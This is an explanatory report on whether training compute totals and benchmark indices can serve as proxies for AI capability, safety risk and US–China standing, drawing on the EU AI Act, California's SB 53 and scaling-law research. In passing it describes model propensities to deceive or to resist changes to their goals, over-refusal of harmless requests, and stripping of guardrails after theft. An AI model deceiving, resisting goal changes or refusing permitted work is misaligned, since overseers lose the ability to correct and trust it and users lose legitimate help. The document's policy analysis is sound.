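# Compute totals and benchmark indices as proxies for AI safety and national standing

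## What an index can stand in for, and how to test it

Governments, AI companies and journalists often sum up the state of artificial intelligence in a single number, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, a combined score from many tests, or the size of a country's stock of AI chips. These numbers are fairly easy to obtain and compare. People usually want to know things that are harder to measure, such as whether a model could help somebody build a weapon or whether one country could cut another off from the technology. A number used in place of one of these things is a *proxy*, and the thing itself is the *target*.

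Two common claims rest on proxies. The first is that a model is dangerous if its training took more than a certain amount of computing power. The EU's AI Act contains a cautious version of this claim. Under the Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and a model with such capabilities counts as one "with systemic risk" (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of July 2026). A recital to the Act, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website, describes the training total as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The drafters therefore regarded the total as a proxy for capability, and inferring danger from capability is a further step.

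The other claim is that a country is ahead because its models score higher. In October 2026 Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, put the best Chinese models just 3% behind their US rivals on benchmark scores, against about 15% earlier in the year, and saw this as further reason to doubt that American supremacy in AI will last. The scores, reported in The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, come from LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles for AI models: 83.4 for Anthropic's best model and 81.1 for V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The gap of 2.3 points is about 3% of the higher score. It is equally valid to compare the points each model missed, 16.6 against 18.9, which makes DeepSeek's shortfall 14% larger than Anthropic's, but neither percentage measures national supremacy in AI.

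### The numbers themselves

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on the kind of number that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, distinguish this total from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Their example is Nvidia's A100 processor, which can do 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, one A100 would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 operations, which is why developers run tens of thousands of chips in parallel.

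A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A capability index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind it, likens the index to an IQ test and cautions that a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given date. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which holds the Act's definitions, ties "high-impact capabilities" to what these models can do. That standard therefore changes with every strong release, while the compute threshold remains at 10^25 until the Commission amends it.

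### Three things people want to know

One target is capability, meaning what a model can do, but even this can't be measured directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls it a *construct*, a social science term for a theoretical quantity that can't be measured the way a person's height can. Evaluators see a set of answers and infer an ability from them. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, illustrates how loose this inference is with the example of a maths test, where someone who gets 6 out of 10 isn't necessarily 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4.

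Safety is harder, partly because the word covers several things. A model may have a dangerous ability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. It also has propensities, which are what it tends to do rather than what it could do. And its developer may have added safeguards, such as filters or restricted access. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary tool that developers can use to comply with the AI Act, separates these in its list of risk sources. The list, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has separate headings for capabilities, propensities (such as a tendency to deceive or to resist changes to its goals) and "affordances", which include the tools a model can reach and how easily an attacker could remove its guardrails.

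If a company puts a filter in front of a finished model to block questions about nerve agents, the risk falls. Training compute doesn't change, since training is over, and the model's score on a general benchmark barely changes. If thieves then steal the model and run it without the filter, the risk jumps, but both numbers again stay the same. Counting FLOP more carefully would not reveal either change in risk.

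Risk also depends on factors outside the model. Heim and Koessler mention how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are to use AI, and how well institutions cope with attacks and failures. For some harms, they are unsure whether more capable models raise or lower the risk. People use and rely on more capable models more widely, so a failure does more harm, but more accurate models may also fail less often. Heim and Koessler know of no data showing which effect is larger.

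National standing, the remaining target, is even less well defined. A country can make strong models, own the chips and data centres that run them, use AI widely in its economy, or control AI by being able to deny it to others. A LiveBench score is evidence about the first of these, and mostly about the very best models. Comparing the best American and Chinese scores doesn't measure the depth of either country's field. The table behind Lea's 3% had only three Chinese models in its top 15, which looks like a comfortable American lead. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), a commentary in Fortune, looks at developers instead and compares three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones.

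Companies in one country can use AI models made in another. For a report published in El Financiero as *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), Bloomberg Businessweek had seven models build a website for an imaginary coffee seller. Most of the sites worked fully. The work cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max, though OpenAI's budget model was nearly as cheap at $4.35. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models and run them on local servers. Chinese companies made these models, but American companies can use them cheaply and Washington could still ban them, so it isn't obvious that there is a single answer to which country is ahead.

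### Four tests of a proxy

A proxy should at least move with its target, so that when one is higher the other tends to be higher too. Statisticians express this as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Heim and Koessler describe a chain from training compute to risk, in which compute correlates with loss (roughly, the size of a model's prediction errors), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these links is perfect, and the imperfections compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the three correlations were 0.8 in size and compute had no other bearing on risk. In a simple linear model, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51 in size, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

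The relation also has to hold across the whole range in which people use the proxy. Height helps predict who might play professional basketball, but it is a poor guide to which professional is best, because nearly all of them are tall. Frontier models are similarly close together, so a correlation found by comparing weak models with strong ones may not help much in comparing them. The relation can even reverse. Heim and Koessler cite tasks on which models got worse as they grew, though on some of these tasks they improved again with further growth. An index can also fail when it is extended to a new group. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an attempt to put people and AI models on one scale. Most people do almost perfectly on certain abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on advanced science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single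 score cannot place people above those models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions.

A proxy should also be stable over time. Because algorithms improve, the same number of FLOP now produces a more capable model than it did a few years ago. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts the usual life of a benchmark at one to three years, after which the leading models all score near the maximum and the test no longer distinguishes them.

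The last test is whether the proxy still works when people try to change it. A measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it, which is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. A company may want a high score to show customers and a low one to show a regulator. Compute does rather well on this test. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer who cuts training compute but keeps the same methods ends up with a weaker model, so lowering the number also removes some of the danger. With a single benchmark, a developer might shift the score without changing the model's abilities much.

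All four tests need an independent measure of the target, which may not exist for severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body, compares frontier AI with aviation, where regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of how aircraft fail. Frontier AI has no such record, so researchers often have to compare one proxy with another.

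### When measures agree and when they don't

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces formal checks of whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure back to psychological testing, which dealt with things like personality that nobody can verify directly. Two of those checks, convergent and discriminant validity, recur in work on AI. Convergent validity means that measures of the same thing agree, and discriminant validity means that measures of different things disagree or at least agree less.

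If a class takes two maths tests and a reading test, the pupils who do best on one maths test should mostly do best on the other, and the maths rankings should match the reading ranking less closely. But if one maths test consists of long stories that each contain a sum, its results may match the reading results more closely than those of the other maths test. The teacher then has good reason to suspect that it largely measures reading.

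*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that one can't tell. A prejudiced model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Across the models, rankings by BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than rankings on other bias benchmarks, with an average correlation 0.15 higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A model's BBQ accuracy may therefore improve because the model reasons better, even if it is about as biased as before.

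The same study also compared benchmarks that test whether a model refuses harmful requests with benchmarks that test whether it refuses harmless ones by mistake. Models that do well on the first kind tend to do badly on the second. This suggests that the over-refusal tests catch a fault that ordinary refusal tests miss, as they were designed to do.

Neither check is conclusive. Two tests can agree because they share a format. In one of their analyses, Desai and colleagues found that a common scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a common subject did. A lack of agreement isn't necessarily a fault, either. They give the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five distinct signs that don't have to rise and fall together. National standing is probably more like the Apgar score than like ability in maths. A country's chips, models and adoption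 can diverge and all still matter, but then somebody has to decide how much each one counts, which correlations can't determine.

### Filter and verdict

How closely an index must track what it stands in for depends on how people use it. Describing a trend requires the weakest link. Heim and Koessler report that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and that can be true whatever it implies about risk. Filtering, which means picking out cases for a closer look, requires an index that misses few serious cases. Ranking requires a stronger link, because the order has to be right even between close scores such as 83.4 and 81.1. Making a decision requires the strongest link, because no later step will catch a mistake. For example, the Code of Practice lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an older one only if three conditions hold: its benchmark scores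 are at most negligibly higher, the developer foresees no materially different way for it to do harm, and the developer knows of no difference in propensities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

A hypothetical example shows how much filtering can differ from deciding. Suppose there are 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous, and a regulator sets a training-compute threshold.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
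|---|---|---|---|
| Above the line | 19 | 181 | 200 |
| Below the line | 1 | 799 | 800 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The line works very well as a filter, because inspectors who look only at models above it do a fifth of the work and still examine 19 of the 20 dangerous ones. It is a terrible basis for a ban, which would block 181 harmless models in order to stop 19 dangerous ones. Raising the line would spare some harmless models but miss more dangerous ones. If 40 models were above a higher line, 12 of them dangerous, a ban would still block 28 harmless models and would miss 8 dangerous ones.

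Adding a second stage works better. Suppose inspectors test the 200 models directly, correctly flag 18 of the 19 dangerous ones and wrongly flag 9 of the 181 harmless ones. Their list then has 27 models, two thirds of them dangerous, and 2 of the original 20 dangerous models have been missed.

Specialists recommend roughly this arrangement. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) rejects compute thresholds as a condition for letting a risky activity go ahead but accepts them as an initial filter, which the Frontier Model Forum also considers their best use. Heim and Koessler add that the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and less final its consequences should be. They compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant has passed a certain concentration and only then investigates thoroughly.

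The share of false alarms also depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 models were dangerous and the line had the same error rates as in the table, catching 95% of the dangerous models and about 18% of the harmless ones. It would now flag 190 dangerous models and about 148 harmless ones. Most flagged models would then be dangerous, even though compute would be no better at telling the two kinds apart. Regulators who draw a real line can't yet tell which of these situations they are in. Heim and Koessler describe the risk at any given amount of compute as highly uncertain, so they expect that a low line may catch too many models and a high one too few.

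## Training compute as a measure of capability

### Counting the operations

Hardly anyone counts a model's training operations one by one. For language models there is a standard shortcut:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model processes during training. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations.

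*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, and Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Because only the active parameters are used to process a token, the estimate should count only those, as *UberWeb* (2026) does for open models. Training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and would put DeepSeek-V3 above Llama.

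DeepSeek's hardware figures offer a way to check this. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. A total of 3.3 × 10^24 operations works out at roughly 340 trillion a second per chip, about a third of the H800's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is plausible for a large training run. The higher total would require over 6,000 trillion a second, which is more than the chip can do.

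The shortcut formula is only approximate. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 15 trillion tokens, *UberWeb* uses it to get 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) gives 9.46 × 10^23, about 30% more, presumably because it includes operations that the formula ignores. An error of that size hardly matters when one model used ten times as much compute as another, but it could matter to a developer just below a legal threshold.

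Llama 3.1 405B is estimated to have used more than 11 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3, which came out five months later. But in the two companies' own tests, DeepSeek-V3 scored about the same on MMLU, a general knowledge test (88.5 against 88.6), and higher on the science questions of GPQA (59.1 against 51.1). Test conditions may have differed a little, but if compute measured capability directly, Llama should have scored much higher on both.

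### Why compute predicts capability at all

The case for compute rests on scaling laws, which are regular relations between the resources that go into training and a model's loss, or prediction error. A typical law has the form

loss = E + A × F^(−α)

where F is training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to smaller training runs. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the removable part of the error by the same fraction. Meta relied on such laws to choose the size of its largest Llama model before paying to train it.

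A law of this kind depends on the developer using the compute sensibly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists two DeepMind models with nearly equal training compute: Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 325 billion tokens, and Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens. Chinchilla was the better model because Gopher was too large for the amount of text DeepMind trained it on.

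Within one family, more compute does bring higher scores. These are Meta's results for the three Llama 3.1 models, with compute from the formula:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 48.3 | 32.8 | 51.9 |
| 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 66.4 | 46.7 | 68.0 |
| 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 73.3 | 51.1 | 73.8 |

The second increase in compute brings smaller gains than the first, but it is also a smaller increase, and test scores can't go above 100. This makes it hard to tell from one benchmark how steadily capability rises with compute.

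Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by placing 179 models on one capability scale, which they fitted to results from 38 benchmarks without using any information about compute. The original GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Plotted against the logarithm of training compute, the scores lie close to a straight line:

C = k log F + b

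C is capability, F is training compute, and the logarithm is natural. The slope k measures how much capability rises with the logarithm of compute. At the paper's average value of 0.168, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. The other term, b, covers everything that makes a model more capable at a given level of compute, and changes in b make the relation drift over time.

### Reading progress from b

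Later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so estimating k from all models at once would attribute the gains from both to compute. Ho and colleagues therefore looked for model families in which one developer had used the same algorithms and data at several sizes. They had enough data for only three families, all Meta's Llama models, with four models in each.

Once k is known, subtracting k log F from a model's capability score gives its b. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. If an old and a new model are equally capable, k log F + b is the same for both, so the old model's compute divided by the new model's is e^(rise in b / k). For one year this is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, which means the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

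The three families give very different answers, however:

| Family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7 to 50) |

The full range is therefore 1× to 50× a year, where 1× means no progress. Most of this uncertainty comes from k, which affects the estimate twice. If k is small, compute explains less of the improvement between models, so b must have risen faster. The calculation then divides the rise in b by k and exponentiates the result, so a small k increases the estimate again. If the rise in b stayed at 0.297, lowering k from 0.20 to 0.12 would increase the estimate from about 4× to about 12×. Because the rise in b also grows, the estimate reaches 20×.

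Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value but know of no strong reason to drop it. Meta's report says the company used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones after pre-training. This may explain the value, since it would narrow the gap between large and small models and so lower k. But Meta also trained the smaller models for longer than was efficient, which should raise k, and twelve models from one company are too few to determine whether the explanation is right.

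Other methods in the same study don't narrow the range much. Estimating k from all models with known compute gives 2.7× a year at the capability frontier, which is probably too low for the reason above. A regression on compute and release date gives 20×. Comparing similar models gives a median of about 10×, with individual results from 2× to 400×, but this method can produce implausible estimates. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the compute. If that monthly rate continued for a year, the improvement would be 5^12-fold, or about 244 million-fold.

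### Why the estimates disagree

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the least compute needed to reach each capability level has fallen. The median across levels is 16× a year, and a weighted average is about 60×. The paper's overall estimate for the following year is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. An older estimate, based on models from 2012 to 2023, was about 3× a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* settles on 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, but presents this as a guess that might change from one day to the next.

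At the other end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts algorithmic progress at around 1.6× a year. This measure is slightly different from MIRI's because it holds the data and model size fixed, while MIRI's method counts any change that lets a developer reach the same score with less compute, including better data and better post-training.

Data may account for much of the gap. Beren (2025) argues that it does in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. He cites the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, which each have revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI developers. Epoch AI finds this argument at least partly convincing. Almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so a tenfold efficiency gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient, and the two designs don't look different enough to explain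 that. However, some studies that try to exclude models trained on other models' output still find fast progress.

A second explanation, which poses a bigger problem for the equation, is that an innovation might raise k instead of b, so that it helps more the more compute a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's description of the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The paper estimates progress of about 2.1× a year and attributes 88% of the gain, measured in logarithms, to changes that depend on scale. If that is right, much of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from the growth of compute, and a developer with a fixed budget would benefit less than the yearly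 rates suggest. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so applying the results to recent models means extrapolating across at least five orders of magnitude.

### What a fixed amount of compute buys

Researchers often express these gains as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. At 3× a year, 10^25 FLOP does the work of 9 × 10^25 two years later, and at 6× a year it does the work of 3.6 × 10^26. The same arithmetic shows how little compute would then be needed for a capability that once took 10^25:

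| Estimate | Fall per year | Compute needed two years later (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, data and model size fixed | 1.6× | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| Older estimate, models of 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| MIRI | 20× | 2.5 × 10^22 |

At 6× a year, the requirement falls below the 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The table uses the same rate at every scale, an assumption that the work on transformers and LSTMs puts in doubt.

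The same amount of training compute can now produce a more capable model than it once did. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU. Epoch AI derives an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year from this comparison. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites a range of 3× to 60× and concludes that any fixed limit on training would have to come down over time.

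### What the total misses

Pre-training has become more efficient, which people could correct for by adjusting the compute figures every year or so. Developers have also changed what they use compute for, and this is harder to correct for.

The largest change is reinforcement learning after pre-training. The model attempts problems, often in maths or programming, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI, in an article written with Google DeepMind staff, compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it. The score on GPQA Diamond rose from 48% to 77%, and on a set of hard maths problems from 50% to 95%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a maths competition from 10% to 71%, using a fifth as much compute as pre-training. A plain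 total counts each of these operations the same as a pre-training operation, even though it would have achieved much less in pre-training.

Part of o1's lead over GPT-4o comes from compute used when the model is run, because o1 works through a problem at length before it answers. Training totals don't include this compute. A model's capability therefore also depends on how much its user spends on running it, and on whether it can search the web or run code. *The Price of Progress* (2025) argues that much recent progress on benchmarks has been possible only with more expensive models. It also finds that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, so an ability that only rich users can afford soon becomes affordable to others.

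Distillation hides compute in another model. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and normally reports only the student's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. *Scaling with Collapse* shows what the choice of boundary does to the count for Google's Gemma 3 12B:

| What the count includes | FLOP |
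|---|---|
| The student's training | 1.34 × 10^24 |
| Also running the teacher to produce its answers | 2.46 × 10^24 |
| Also training the teacher | 5.80 × 10^24 |

The last figure is more than four times the first. It isn't obvious which one is right, since a single teacher model can serve many students, and adding all of its compute to each student's total would count the same work repeatedly. DeepSeek-V3 also has this problem. DeepSeek improved the model's reasoning by distilling from one of its R1 models, in a final stage that took only 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours reported. The company says this total excludes earlier research and experiments.

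Distillation lets developers reach an existing level of capability with less compute, but according to Epoch AI it doesn't let them reach higher levels with the same compute. It therefore distorts compute as a measure of capability more for companies that are catching up than for those at the frontier, although some frontier models may be partly distilled too. OpenAI's o3, for example, may have been distilled in part from GPT-4.5.

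Epoch AI's estimates of training compute leave out the generation of synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes for another to train on. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text with GPT-4o took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. That share is unusually high, but developers now also use models to filter data, add worked steps to maths problems and build practice environments, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.

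### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Each earlier GPT generation took roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. If that pattern had continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Instead, it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. OpenAI hasn't published either model's total, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) calls it "very likely" that GPT-5's was lower.

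GPT-5 was nevertheless clearly better than GPT-4.5, scoring 2.65 to its 2.09 on the scale of Ho and colleagues. With k at 0.168, closing that gap through compute alone would take about 28 times as much. OpenAI closed it with less compute, so b must have risen by more than 0.56 in half a year, compared with about 0.15 at the usual pace. Some of the difference comes from compute used at inference, because GPT-5's score is from its high-effort setting and GPT-4.5 doesn't reason at length before answering.

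According to Epoch AI, OpenAI focused on reinforcement learning on a smaller model. In Epoch AI's illustrative example, a model like GPT-4.5 might cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, OpenAI could reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. Applying those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments than OpenAI could spare when Anthropic's models were ahead at coding.

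GPT-5 may appear to be an exception only because the comparison covers just the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for all research and development was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably larger than that behind the model it is compared with. Counting all of this compute might restore the expected order, but the total would reflect the company's budget more than the model.

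In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the models trained with the most compute were often not the best ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the compute behind the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. Yet Epoch AI estimates that most of the best models from that period used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4.

### Where compute still separates models

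GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4 was consistent with scaling, though the model looks like a failure of scaling when compared with GPT-5. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* treats Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models as a natural experiment. They range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months, so methods had little time to improve between them. If their trend is extended from GPT-4 to a model with ten times its pre-training compute, the predicted performance is about the same as GPT-4.5's, or slightly lower.

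Compute is therefore a good guide when the models come from the same period, the developers used similar training methods, and the totals differ by a factor of about ten. Smaller differences are a poor guide because, with k at 0.168, doubling the compute adds only about 0.12 units, roughly what better methods add in five months. Between developers, even a tenfold difference may not be enough. Llama 3.1 405B's compute advantage over DeepSeek-V3 should have been worth about 0.4 units, and five months of average progress would have made up less than a third of that.

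Outsiders can't confidently make even this rough comparison for the newest closed models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed tests of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, but Anthropic and OpenAI publish no training totals for their closed models of that year. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5, but no public figure is available to check this. The missing totals also affect estimates of progress. Someone replying in the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* accepts that leaving out closed models is a weakness and guesses that the true rate is higher.

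## Compute thresholds as a test for dangerous models

A compute threshold places extra legal duties on developers who train a model with more than a set amount of compute. Small differences in compute are a poor guide to which of two models is better, so any threshold will misclassify some models. How much these errors matter depends on how the law treats models above the threshold.

### The lines in law

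The EU AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, according to a recital quoted by Heim and Koessler. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attackers.

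Exceeding the compute threshold creates only a presumption, which the developer can contest. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines require the developer to base its argument on the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. According to *Chapter V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of this part of the Act, it can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria include the model's size, training data, capabilities and number of users. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) justifies this power on the grounds that a model behind the state of the art may still pose systemic risk because of how many people it reaches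 or what software developers build around it.

California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It mostly requires disclosure. Developers must publish information about how they manage risk, and the law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10^26. Illinois's SB 315 uses developer revenue.

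According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the first compute threshold in force was in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, is above Europe's threshold but below California's, which is ten times higher. This gap also affects which companies have to comply. At the rather optimistic chip prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, the computing for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26.

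### From compute to capability

Heim and Koessler's case starts from scaling laws, under which more training compute lowers prediction error, and lower error tends to bring more capability. Sara Hooker disputes this premise in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relation is changing quickly and that thresholds require better predictions of which abilities will appear at which scale than anyone can make. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her view as saying that the link between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always bring more risk, partly because capability also depends on how people use a model.

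Some evidence supports this unpredictability. During GPT-3's development, early models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring rather than sudden changes in the models. But *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* replies that all-or-nothing measures, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, are often the ones that matter.

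Hooker sees the unpredictability as a reason to distrust thresholds, while Heim and Koessler see it as a reason to have them. They reason that if nobody knows what the largest model yet will be able to do, it should be inspected first. This seems right for models beyond the current frontier, but it gives much less support to a fixed threshold that frontier models passed years ago.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how a fixed compute threshold can miss a capable model. Its training took about a third of the EU's figure, yet it roughly matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on the tests described earlier. The EU's presumption covers Llama but apparently not DeepSeek-V3. The Act's broad method of counting might raise DeepSeek-V3's total somewhat, but the total would have to triple to reach the threshold. The Commission could still designate such a model, but only if someone identified it first.

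Heim and Koessler expect the relation between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust the threshold. They also think improvements made after pre-training are unlikely to let a model skip several generations, even though these can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

The recommendation to count only pre-training compute has aged badly. Its proponents reasoned that fine-tuning typically added around 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. DeepSeek later used a fifth as much compute on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero as on pre-training, and GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5, probably with less total training compute. The EU's broader count now looks like the better choice.

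A compute threshold can still work as a filter when the model trained with less compute is the more capable one, as with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, as long as both models are above the threshold. It misses capable models that fall below it.

### From capability to danger

The second premise is that more capable models are more dangerous, partly because people can misuse them to do more harm. Heim and Koessler concede that this link is loose too, since the danger also depends on the outside factors described earlier and on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

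Small specialised models are the hardest case for compute thresholds. A biological design tool may do only one thing, such as predicting the shape of a protein. Such tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, according to research that Heim and Koessler cite, and data quality matters much more to their performance. A threshold low enough to include them would cover a large number of laboratories and companies, many of them harmless. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology at all, and say evidence on scaling is thin even for language models trained on biological data.

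The EU's power of designation doesn't solve this problem because it covers only general-purpose models. Under the definition reproduced in *Annex XIII* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, these must show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of tasks competently. A dangerous protein tool would probably fall outside both the compute presumption and the power of designation. Heim and Koessler argue that other laws should deal with specialised models, which is reasonable only where those laws exist.

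California's legislators acknowledged in a finding of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text of the law.

Large harmless models are an easier problem because the EU can lift the extra duties if a developer shows that its model is safe. But the developer has to make the case, and Heim and Koessler point out that it is difficult to prove that a model lacks an ability. A tester who fails to get dangerous help out of a model may have asked in the wrong way. Fewer developers may therefore get the duties lifted than the rule suggests.

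Other harms have little to do with a model's size. A small model can produce sexual images of people without their consent, infringe copyright or discriminate against job applicants. Defenders of thresholds generally agree that these harms need rules for all models or for particular uses instead of a compute threshold.

### Measuring early and checking from outside

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, using the planned size of the model and the amount of data. This gives compute a practical advantage over almost everything else a regulator might measure. The early estimate matters for precautions that must be in place during training, such as protecting the model from theft, because a test of the finished model comes too late.

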